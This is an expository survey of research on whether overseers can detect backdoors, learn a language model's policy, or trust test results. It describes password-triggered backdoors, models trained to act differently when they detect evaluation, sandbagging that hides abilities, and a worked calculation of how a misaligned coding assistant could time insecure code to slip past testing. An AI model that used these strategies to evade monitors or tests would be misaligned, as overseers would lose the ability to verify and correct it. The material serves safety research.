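On December 2, the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, citing recent discoveries that affect some systems in use. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no systems and published no methods, so outsiders can't yet tell whether Kearns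 and Valiant's assumptions are false.

Their conclusion does not depend on RSA, however, because the argument works for any public-key code with simple enough decryption, including some based on lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of current standards. The panel reports no improved attack on lattices without that structure, and considers other results from the same work to be evidence for the security of those lattices.

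OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on October 26. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, a paper from July 2026, had relied on that hypothesis. But the refutation gives an overseer no usable learning method. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

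Pseudorandom functions have the most secure foundation because they can be built from any one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to invert). If no one-way functions existed, the post-quantum replacements for RSA would also be insecure.

### Judging one input at a time

An overseer may not need to learn the policy. Christiano and colleagues ask only whether a defender can tell if the model is behaving abnormally on one given input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, a model can in theory be altered undetectably when the defender has no particular input to examine.

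In this game, an attacker alters a function on a random trigger and on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the altered function with the trigger or the original function with an ordinary input, and must tell which. The attacker knows the defender's method and chooses the distribution of inputs, but both functions must come from the same agreed class. The defender has a complete description of the function it receives and can run it.

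The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Otherwise, the attacker could remove an existing oddity instead of adding one, and the defender could not tell which had happened.

The defender predicts the original function's answer by a majority vote over many random samples. Larger samples make the prediction more accurate but are more likely to include altered answers. Christiano and colleagues use samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, so that at most about one sample in five contains an altered answer.

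The chatbot that refuses questions about doses within some range belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 2. If the attacker may alter one answer in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. A prediction based on unaltered answers is then wrong, on average, at most once in 100,000 times. With enough votes, the defender loses the game at most about three times in 100,000.

For a class with VC dimension d, the defender's best possible chance of winning is 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε, or one half if that is larger. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. No method can do better when the inputs are d equally likely points that the class shatters and coin tosses set the original answers. Changing the answer on the trigger alone then alters a fraction 1/d of the inputs, and the resulting pattern is just as random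 as the original.

Rare triggers are the hardest to find by testing, but here their rarity helps the defender. If a 200-bit password is the trigger in a network with 8 billion weights, random tests would never find it, but the defender's samples would never contain it either, so they would show only the network's normal answers. Such a network has a VC dimension of at most 128 billion, so about 13 trillion samples would be enough to predict its normal answer with an error rate of 1 percent. Computation is again the obstacle, because the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

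### When detection is easier than learning

If a class has an efficient learner, the defender can use it in place of the slow prediction method, so efficient learning implies efficient detection. The reverse is false, as Christiano and colleagues show with a class of randomly chosen functions. Any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an altered function close enough to the original, and the defender wins automatically. A learner still fails, because the functions' answers follow no pattern. Christiano and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, since it needs an enormous table of random answers.

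Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the branch for each bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. As of 2024, Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient method for learning moderate-sized trees from uniformly random examples. A defender can protect such a tree by running it once on the given input and counting the bits it checks before reaching a leaf.

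Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may alter one answer in a trillion.

- A random input reaches any particular leaf that lies 20 or more questions deep with a probability of at most 1 in 2^20. With 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf that deep is below 0.1 percent.
- If the original tree answers the trigger after j questions and the altered tree after k, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. That is a share of at least 1 in 2^(j+k), so j + k must be at least 40.
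- The original tree almost always needs fewer than 20 questions, so the altered tree must need more than 20.

A defender who raises an alarm at 20 or more questions is therefore wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time. This method uses information about how the function reaches its answer, whereas the voting method uses only the answers.

If one-way functions exist and a strong form of program obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance on general circuits of polynomial size, even with the circuit's full description. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its behavior stays the same but its workings are unreadable. The best-known basis for such obfuscation, from 2021, includes an assumption about elliptic curves, so the discoveries announced in December could undermine this result while leaving pseudorandom functions intact. Christiano and colleagues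 left open whether shallow circuits can be defended efficiently.

### Networks produced by ordinary training

These hardness theorems show that every efficient method fails on some members of a class. Other members may be easy. The class of circuits that contains pseudorandom functions, for example, also contains the policy that always answers "safe", which is easy to learn. Neither these theorems nor the results on the difficulty of verifying networks from their weights establish whether a particular trained network is one of the hard members.

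Training is itself a fairly efficient way of learning from examples, so if pseudorandom functions are secure, a model can't learn to compute one by training on examples of it. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to acquire a pseudorandom policy just by imitating data, although a developer could build one in, and an agent can compute one by running encryption software.

Someone with the training data and enough computing power could also repeat the training and get a network that performs about as well on similar data. But the new network might behave differently on inputs that were rare in training, and a trigger would be one of those inputs.

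Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only when it detects signs of training. They point out that the analogy fails in one respect, because the trigger in the game is random, while the training data and the network's architecture determine when a deceptively aligned model misbehaves. Since a learning process caused this misbehavior, a defender who uses a similar process may reproduce it. The researchers have more hope for methods that examine how the model computes its answer, as the defense for decision trees does, but they know of few examples.

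The negative result for circuits doesn't transfer directly either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation used in their proof, though a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. A developer also has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In their circuit example, a defender who knew one secret from the construction could easily detect the trigger.

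## Assumptions under which behavior can be predicted

An overseer who has good reason to rule out the policies in a class that are hardest to predict may be able to predict the rest. The assumption that rules them out must hold for real systems and be strong enough to support predictions. For language models, the most developed proposal concerns a pattern in their next-token probabilities.

### Low logit rank

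A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues define a token's logit as the logarithm of its probability minus the average of the logarithms for all tokens. They arrange the logits in a matrix. Each row is a history, or the text so far. Each column pairs a future, or some text to append, with one candidate for the token after it. Each cell holds that token's logit after the history and the future. L\* fills in a similar table, with safe or unsafe responses in place of logits.

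Each row covers every possible future, so it determines how the model would continue from that row's history. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be produced by multiplying rows by fixed numbers and adding the results. A model has logit rank d if each of its logit matrices has rank at most d.

Suppose the row for history C equals twice the row for A minus the row for B. If "yes" has a logit of 1.5 when a given future follows A and 0.5 when it follows B, it has a logit of 2.5 when the same future follows C. The coefficients 2 and −1 apply to every future and every token, so an overseer who knows them can predict the model's whole reply to C by querying only A and B.

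The same coefficients still apply as the text gets longer. Suppose the model writes the token y after C. The row for "C, then y" consists of the cells in C's row whose future begins with y, so it equals twice the row for "A, then y" minus the row for "B, then y". If an overseer has a few basis histories for each text length, and knows how to combine the next length's basis rows to get the row for each basis history plus one token, they can keep track of a text with d numbers and never query the model again. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, proved that the models with logit rank d are exactly those that can be computed this way, using a state of d numbers that each token updates by a fixed linear rule.

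### Learning a low-rank model from queries

Random samples are not enough to learn such a model efficiently, because a model of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity. Golowich and colleagues therefore let the learner submit any text and see the logits of all possible next tokens. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Draw texts from the model and cut them off at various points to get histories. Record the logits after each history for a small set of futures, and choose a basis from which nearly all the other histories follow.
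2. Draw new texts from the model, predict their logits from the basis, and compare the predictions with the model's own logits.
3. If a prediction fails on some future, add that future to the set and start again.
4. Stop when every prediction passes.

Each future added in step 3 reveals a direction in a d-dimensional space that the earlier futures did not cover. This can happen only about d times for each position in the text, so the algorithm must stop. It also solves linear constraints that keep the multipliers small, since they could otherwise grow exponentially with the length of the text.

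The theorem bounds the number of queries by a polynomial. For a model of logit rank d, texts of T tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens and an error of ε, the bound is proportional to T¹³d⁴V/ε⁴, ignoring logarithms. For 100-token texts, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 50,000 and an error of 0.1, that comes to about 5 × 10⁴² queries, which is far fewer than the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts but far more than anyone could make. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000 that writes roughly readable stories, including one in which a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

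### Do real models have low logit rank?

The theorem allows for an average error ε between the model's logits and the entries of a rank-d matrix, because no real model has exactly low logit rank. Golowich and colleagues measured this error for OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion weights. They generated 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens from the model and approximated the resulting matrix with matrices of rank 5 to 500. The error hardly changed when they used only half or a quarter of the cells. This suggests it would be similar for the full matrix, which is too large to compute.

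But the error fell only as d^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem requires an error below about d^−9.5. At rank 500, the theorem allows an error of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, while 500^−0.1 is about 0.5. Raising the rank widens the gap, because the allowed error falls much faster than the model's error. The full condition is stricter still, because the allowed error also shrinks with the 31st power of the text length and the fourth power of the vocabulary size. Golowich and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm could tolerate an error that doesn't shrink with d.

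Their earlier paper tested a wider range of models, including versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, on encyclopedia text, scientific papers, code and mathematics. It measured how fast the matrix's singular values, which give the sizes of its independent components, decline. If the i-th value falls as i^−α with α above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the matrix. If α is below 1/2, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix. For OLMo-7b, α was about 0.536. Because this is only slightly above 1/2, the paper's bound on the error falls slowly, as the rank to the power −0.036, and halving the bound takes about 200 million times the rank. For OLMo-1b before any training, α was about 0.374, so the pattern comes from training, not just from the architecture.

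Even an imperfect approximation can support predictions. Golowich and colleagues used OLMo-1b to continue 50 passages of encyclopedia text. To generate each continuation, they queried the model only on scrambled, meaningless texts and combined the logits. The results were closer to the model's real behavior than the continuations of an earlier training checkpoint, at least over the 15 tokens they tested. However, to find the right combination, they first had to query the model on the passage itself, followed by scrambled text. An overseer who wanted to predict the answer to a prompt without submitting it would need to get the combination elsewhere. Golowich and colleagues suggest getting it from a weaker model, because different models share many of the same linear relationships. The method might also let users get around filters that block harmful prompts.

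### A password in a rank-2 model

The theorem guarantees a small total variation distance between the copy's distribution over whole texts and the model's. The prompt is part of the text, so each prompt counts in proportion to how often the model would write it. If the model would write a prompt with probability below ε, the copy can answer that prompt in any way and still meet the guarantee.

Suppose a model writes 20 random bits followed by "safe" or "unsafe", and writes "unsafe" only after the password. All histories of the same length lead to the same continuations, except the one that begins the password. The matrix therefore has only two different rows, and its rank is at most 2. This is nearly as simple as a model can be by this measure, but finding the password still takes up to 1,048,576 questions. Half of all texts begin with the password's first bit, but the row for that bit differs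 from the other row only for the future that contains the remaining 19 bits. The algorithm will almost certainly stop with a copy that always writes "safe", whose total variation distance from the model is less than one in a million.

So no algorithm can learn every low-rank model exactly with polynomially many queries. Measuring the rank doesn't reveal the password either, because giving a model one exceptional one-token answer raises its rank by at most 1.

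A copy can also be close to a model on average and still differ in an ability that matters. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. They then trained a copy on the model's full logits for similar problems. This closed 99 percent of the gap between their distributions, by the usual measure, but the copy gained only 56 percent of the improvement in mathematics. Training on solutions the model wrote recovered 96 percent of the improvement.

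### Access to logits

Nie and colleagues also point out that most commercial interfaces return scores for only the top few tokens, such as 5 or 20. They calculated how far apart two distributions can be if both fit the same answer. If the interface shows relative scores for the top 20 tokens, each hidden token could have almost no probability or as much as the lowest token shown. The largest possible total variation distance then averaged 0.91 for the mathematics model, and 0.81 when 100 tokens were shown. If the interface gives actual probabilities, the largest possible distance is the total probability of the hidden tokens, which averaged 0.18 when the top 20 were shown. These figures apply to one answer at a time, and the researchers leave open how much a learner could recover by combining answers to adaptively chosen questions.

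An overseer with an ordinary chat window has to estimate the scores by sampling the next token many times, and the number of samples required grows exponentially with the size of the largest logit. Some interfaces let users raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, and this removes the exponential growth. Golowich and colleagues list learning from samples alone, without that setting, as an open problem.

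Other work from 2026 applies the same linear structure to training. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* uses it to explain how a dataset can change a model's behavior in ways that can't be seen in any single example. Lecture notes from MIT describe fine-tuning as movement in a shared space of representations, so weak correlations in the data can add up to changes in unrelated behavior. If that is right, an overseer who has learned a model's policy needs to retest the model after even narrow training.

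### Agents with a known goal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much an overseer who knows an agent's goal can predict about its choices in new situations. They assume that the agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and always takes the decision that this model gives the highest expected utility. The overseer knows the utility, a number from 0 to 1, and has seen the results of every decision in training. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", which means its world model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment.

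Suppose an outside intervention then fixes some variable Z at the value z. The agent is weakly predictable if the overseer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative is better under every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the overseer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the overseer can rule out every dangerous decision.

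The main theorem gives the exact condition. In its simplest form, where the agent sees no other information before deciding, the overseer can rule out decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

E_d[Y | z] · P_d(z) > E_d\*[Y | z] · P_d\*(z) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

Here P_d(z) is the share of training cases in which Z already had the value z under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The training data show what happens in these cases, but not what would happen in the others if something forced Z to take the value z. The left side counts the utility of d as 0 in all the other cases, and the right side counts the utility of d\* as 1. The overseer can rule out d\* only if d has the higher average utility even under these assumptions.

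If the decision doesn't affect Z, the left side is at most P(z) and the right side is at least 1 − P(z). The overseer can therefore rule out a decision only if Z had the value z in more than half of the training cases. Suppose that share is 90 percent, and the cases with Z = z contribute 0.8 to the average utility under d and 0.3 under d\*. Then 0.8 is greater than 0.3 + 0.1, so the agent will not choose d\*. For a password that appears in one training case in a million, no possible data would let the overseer rule out a decision.

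### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an invented medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types, but the overseer can't see a patient's type, only a blood-pressure marker and the outcome.

| Patient type | Marker | Outcome with treatment 0 | Outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill | well |
| 2 | 0 | ill | well |
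| 3 | 0 | well | ill |
| 4 | 1 | well | well |
| 5 | 0 | ill | ill |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that sets the marker to 1. In the training data, 40 percent of patients already had a marker of 1. Treatment 1 cured all of them, and treatment 0 cured half, which is 20 percent of all patients. The data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond with a marker of 1.

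At worst, treatment 1 would cure none of those 60 percent, for a total of 40 percent. At best, treatment 0 would cure all of them, for a total of 80 percent. The AI's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Its preference for treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both numbers are negative, so the overseer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 cures 80 percent of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 cures 20 percent, so the AI would choose treatment 1. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40 percent and treatment 0 cures 80 percent, so the AI would choose treatment 0.

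The assumptions behind these numbers favor the overseer, and weakening them lowers the bounds. A value of −1 means the data provide no information about the preference.

| What the overseer knows | Lowest preference for treatment 1 | Lowest preference for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The second drug sets every marker to 1, and the world model is accurate in training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the world model may be off by a total variation distance of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
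| The same as in the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that is met in at least 90 percent of cases with a good outcome | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90 percent of new patients have a marker of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about the marker has changed | −1 | −1 |

The result in the last row holds whatever data the overseer has. If the overseer knows which variables will change but not how, even a perfect record of a competent agent rules out no behavior after the change. Observing the agent in several environments does help, particularly if experiments in those environments have already fixed some of the variables that will change.

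It is uncertain whether real systems meet these assumptions. Bellot and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that an agent able to solve tasks in many environments must have learned a causal model, and growing evidence that language models contain world models. Neither the proof nor the evidence shows that a system maximizes the utility its overseer has in mind. If the agent's real goal is unrelated to that utility, every bound drops to −1.

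### Inferring the goal first

An overseer could try to infer an AI's goal from its behavior and then predict its actions from that goal, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish goals from planning errors. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions when the competing explanations imply the same behavior in every environment. But the same record of behavior also fits an agent that follows fixed habits and has no goal, and that agent may act differently when the environment changes. The main replies add an assumption that can't be inferred from the record. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 to learn a person's planning errors from tasks whose goals the observer already knows, or to assume that the person plans almost rationally. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if an agent is fully rational, an observer who can design its environments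 needs only a few experiments to learn as much about its goal as behavior can ever reveal. An overseer can put copies of an AI system into many environments far more easily than a psychologist can with a person, but still has to assume that the system plans well and pursues the same goal in all of them.

### Simplicity

People who trust a system because of its long clean record often assume that the simplest rule that fits the record is probably the right one. A simplicity prior formalizes this assumption by halving a policy's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. Ray Solomonoff built a general theory of prediction on such a prior in the 1960s, and Legg's small predictor for easily computed sequences also depends on trying short programs.

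The prior supports two kinds of guarantee. In the first, the overseer predicts each response by a weighted vote of all the policies that fit the record. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. A policy with a description of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so if it is the true one, the overseer makes at most L mistakes, in whatever order the inputs arrive. The second guarantee concerns random samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy of L bits that fits m samples has an error rate of at most

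(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

With δ = 0.05, a policy of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 samples is wrong on at most 0.7 percent of inputs. The bound holds even if the true policy is complicated, although a short policy is then unlikely to fit the samples.

Neither guarantee rules out a password that triggers unsafe behavior. For a 20-bit password, "always safe, except on this string" takes 20 more bits to describe than "always safe", plus c bits to express the exception. Each password policy therefore has 2^−(20+c) times the weight of "always safe". But there are 2^20 of them, so together they have 2^−c times its weight. If c is 10, the odds of a password are about 1 to 1,000 before any testing, and 100,000 safe responses lower them by only a tenth. A longer password doesn't change the initial odds, because each extra bit halves each password's weight and doubles the number of possible passwords. A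 trigger with a short description, such as a particular year, is more likely than any single random string.

The value of c depends on the language in which the overseer writes the descriptions. This choice is unimportant in Solomonoff's theory because its effect on the number of mistakes doesn't grow with the amount of data. But it matters to an overseer deciding whether to release an AI, because each additional bit of c halves the odds of a hidden exception, and nobody knows the right value of c for a neural network.

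Some evidence suggests that trained networks tend to compute simple functions. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image classifiers can memorize training images with random labels. The same networks predict new images well when trained on real labels, so something other than the size of the function class must lead them to rules that generalize. In 2019, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis gave random weights to small networks with 7-bit inputs. Of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions on such inputs, the networks produced simple ones vastly more often than complex ones. The low logit rank of trained language models is a related regularity, although it appears only with training.

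A preference for simple functions doesn't guarantee that a network learns the intended one. Harshay Shah and colleagues found in 2020 that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels and ignore more complex ones that would make them more robust. Suppose every dangerous request in a chatbot's training data contains one of a few alarming words, and no harmless request does. "Refuse when one of these words appears" is a simpler rule than "refuse when the request is dangerous". Both rules fit the data perfectly, so a simplicity prior favors the first.

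## Policies that behave differently when tested

The bounds on sampling and on chosen questions assume that a policy responds to an input the same way whether a tester or a user sends it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars broke that assumption by detecting emissions tests and temporarily switching to a low-emissions mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) lists similar cases, including one in which nobody intended any deception. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replication, so they checked replication rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in all other episodes.

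A policy that behaves differently when tested is still a fixed rule if its inputs include signs that it is being tested. Testing and use then have no inputs in common, so the total variation distance between their input distributions is 1. As a result, Srivastava's bound for passive testing stays at its maximum however many tests the overseer runs.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro separates signs of testing from everything else the system sees. The probability of an action, π(a | h, z), depends on the history h and an extra signal z. A system is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal that has positive mutual information with the evaluation, meaning that seeing the signal changes the odds that a test is under way. Even a weak signal counts, such as a slight difference in how testers format prompts.

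This definition is based on what a system does, regardless of what it suspects. It covers both a model that fails when a familiar prompt format is missing and one that misbehaves only when it expects nobody to check, because the two can look alike during the test. It excludes a model that suspects a test but behaves as usual. For example, *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment with agents acting for fictional employees, found that for two of the employees, suspecting a test didn't change whether the agent deceived the others.

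Two hypotheses about a system are indistinguishable under a test if they give every possible transcript the same probability. The theorem has three conditions:

- The overseer observes behavior on only a finite set of histories.
- The policy class includes policies that depend on the signal.
- Two hypotheses in the class lead to the same actions on every tested history, for every value the signal takes during testing, and to different actions elsewhere.

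Under these conditions, no analysis of the test data can show which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of a transcript depends on how the tester chooses inputs, how the signal varies during testing and how the policy responds, and all three are the same under both hypotheses. A perfect score therefore shows only that the policy complies under the test conditions.

### What the signal changes

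The theorem's third condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second condition. The policies "always safe" and "safe except on one untested string" meet the first and third conditions without any signal. To that extent, the theorem restates the fact that testing doesn't show what a policy does on untested inputs. Santos-Grueiro calls the result illustrative and doesn't present it as a universal impossibility.

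The signal prevents an overseer from relying on exhaustive testing, or on the expectation that failures missed by a large random test are rare. If the password policy's response depends only on the string, an overseer can rule out a password by trying all 1,048,576 strings. If the policy also reads one bit that reveals whether a test is under way, there are twice as many inputs, and the overseer can try only half of them. The untested half contains every input that users send, so failures that never appear in testing could be common in use.

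Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a 10 × 10 grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge over the lava in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. A robust agent ignores the guardrails, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut when few are visible.

| Failures in 100,000 runs | Robust agent | Conditional agent |
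|---|---|---|
| Testing | 9 | 8 |
| Deployment | 24 | 48,381 |

The overseer put guardrails in every test, so the results don't distinguish the agents, and running more tests of the same kind would not help. But ten runs drawn from deployment would expose the conditional agent 99.9 percent of the time.

The second demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion weights. Santos-Grueiro trained it to answer a user's prompt with the label "refuse" if the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) signals an evaluation, and "comply" if it signals deployment. The model outputs only the label, so it never writes anything harmful. It chose the right label every time on user prompts it had not seen in training, as long as the system prompt used the original wording.

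Santos-Grueiro then paraphrased the system prompts to produce 2,880 cases, half meant to indicate evaluation and half deployment. The model gave the right label in 15.9 percent of cases and neither label in two thirds. Of the 960 labels it did give, 959 were "refuse". Santos-Grueiro reports the drop from 100 to 15.9 percent as a "policy risk gap" of 0.84 and interprets it as uncertainty about which policy is active. A simpler reading is that the model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognize evaluations in general.

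The demonstration proves that a language model can have such a policy. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as evidence that a bias toward simple rules won't exclude these policies, because about 1,500 training examples were enough to produce one. But those examples directly trained the model to switch its behavior. They show that a developer could easily install such a policy, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

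### Hiding an ability

A system can also use the signs of a test to hide its abilities, for instance by giving wrong answers to questions about dangerous pathogens. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) studies what an evaluator can conclude about such a system, called the examinee. The theory describes the evaluator and the examinee each by a partition, which groups together the inputs that the agent cannot tell apart. An agent must respond identically to all inputs in a group. One agent is at least as discerning as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can.

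Mahran's main tool is the echo test, in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. In the worked example, each input is a solution to a problem, with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 inputs. The evaluator reads only the final answer.

- An examinee that reads both parts can always reply with validly reasoned work and the same final answer. It passes on all 20 inputs.
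- An examinee that reads only the final answer can give exactly the same replies, so the evaluator has no way to tell it from the first.
- An examinee that mistakes 8 for 3 must give the same reply to both. No reply matches both, so it fails on one of them if the evaluator tries both.

Mahran proves more generally that an examinee at least as discerning as its evaluator can pass as the evaluator's peer, provided every group of inputs contains a possible reply. An examinee that misses a distinction the evaluator makes will fail at least once if the evaluator tries every input. Mahran also proves that no other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about how discerning the examinee is.

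A pass sets a lower bound on what the examinee can distinguish, but not an upper bound. A failure reveals a missing distinction only if the examinee passes whenever it can. The same is true of abilities. A correct proof of a new theorem shows that a model can prove it, but a wrong proof shows that it lacks the ability only if it was trying. A capable model can give the same answers as an incapable one, so a developer who argues from behavioral tests alone that a model could not help build a weapon is assuming that the model did not hold back.

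Other researchers had already observed that tests give only a lower bound on abilities, usually explaining that testers may not have tried hard enough to bring an ability out. Mahran adds that the evaluator's discernment also limits the result, so a better evaluator can help where harder questions may not. If a second evaluator who reads the reasoning joins the first, a cooperative examinee can prove that it reads the reasoning too. An examinee that hides this ability and keeps replying with valid work fails on every flawed solution, just like one that never had the ability. The better evaluator can therefore confirm more abilities but still can't confirm that one is absent.

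Treating failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would also be a mistake. With exhaustive testing, that rule would wrongly flag every honest examinee that fails to make at least one of the evaluator's distinctions, and it would miss a more discerning examinee that was pretending to be only as discerning as the evaluator.

These results rest on the idealized assumptions that the examinee has no memory from one question to the next and can use any response rule its perceptions allow, however hard the rule is to compute. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a real system would have to know which mistakes that model makes, and it may get them wrong. Even if it does, the evaluator learns only that the system differs from that particular weaker model, because some honest system might make the same mistakes as the imitator.

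Exposing a less discerning examinee is harder in practice than the theorem suggests. Nobody can try every prompt, and an examinee that answers at random can pass by luck. Mahran shows that if an examinee confuses two prompts, its chance of passing on both is at most one in four, and repeating the test quickly reduces that chance. A more basic difficulty is that, in this theory, a chatbot that can copy its prompt word for word can tell all prompts apart, so it passes the echo test without being competent at anything else. The useful half of the theory for language models is therefore the half about imitation.

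### Tests that look like real use

Santos-Grueiro concludes that interpretability is necessary to reduce the set of policies that fit the test results. The theorem doesn't show this, since an overseer could instead remove the signal that distinguishes a test from real use. The policy would then have to respond to both with the same probabilities. The overseer still couldn't identify the policy, because some inputs would remain untested, but could again measure the failure rate in use from a random sample as large as such measurements usually require.

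If only a small difference remains between test inputs and real ones, a policy's behavior can differ only slightly between them. Suppose the best possible guesser, shown equal numbers of each, classifies 55 percent correctly. The total variation distance between the two is then 0.1, so the rate of any behavior can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Santos-Grueiro states a similar limit of √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the signal and the setting, in nats. This limit is never tighter than the total variation distance.

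Ten points is still far too much for a claim about rare failures. The best guesser could be right at most 50.05 percent of the time if the distance is to add no more than one in 1,000 to the limit on the failure rate. This is a worst-case requirement, because the tests only have to fool the system under test. But an overseer can't conclude that the system is fooled just because one classifier cannot recognize the tests.

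### A system that plans around the tests

If a system chooses its behavior strategically and cannot tell tests from real use, it cannot plan to misbehave in use without risking exposure in testing. Kovařík and colleagues work through an example in which a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. The company will then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, where "misaligned" means that it wants to write insecure code once released.

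Suppose a company gives a misaligned coding assistant 1,000 tests and rejects it if it writes insecure code on any of them. An assistant that doesn't adapt and writes insecure code 1 percent of the time would almost certainly fail. One that recognizes every test passes them all, and the company learns nothing about how it behaves in use. If the assistant can't tell tests from use, it has to pick a single rate of insecure code for both. A higher rate would produce more insecure code in use but make the assistant less likely to pass. The rate that produces the most insecure code in use, on average, is 1 in 1,001.

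| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Insecure outputs in 10,000 uses, if released |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1 percent of the time | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognizes every test | 100% | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell tests from use | 37% | 10 |
| Sees proof of real use in 1 percent of uses | 100% | 100 |

Even with perfect tests, then, an assistant that passes has a 27 percent chance of being misaligned. To bring the average number of insecure outputs down to one, the company would need about as many tests as uses. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proves that enough tests can either screen out a misaligned system or discipline its behavior as well as the overseer likes. A few tests can also have some effect. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an agent that gains ten times as much from the bad action as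 from the good one and faces at most two simulated trials. The threat of those trials still makes it choose the good action most of the time.

The numbers depend heavily on the values the system is assumed to have. The table assumes that a misaligned assistant gains nothing from writing secure code once deployed. By the same formula, if it valued writing secure code even a thousandth as much as writing insecure code, its best strategy would be never to write insecure code. An overseer cannot read such values from any transcript.

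The last row of the table shows what happens if an occasional clue could appear only in real use. The assistant can write secure code until it sees such a clue, so it passes any number of tests. Clues that appear only in tests are less of a problem. If real use never contains a clue that it is real, the assistant's best chance to write insecure code undetected is when it sees no clue. Some tests contain no clue either, so more tests can still catch it. Chen and colleagues find that screening also works when a system has partial information about whether a task is real. The overseer should therefore prioritize finding features of real use that the tests lack, even if some tests look artificial.

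All of this assumes that the company recognizes insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned system would prefer harmful actions that look innocent, and running more tests would not reveal those.

### How closely tests can match use

The most direct way to make tests realistic is to take them from real use. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations, which avoids many of the cues in prompts that testers write. Outside auditors usually can't access such conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public chat data as a substitute.

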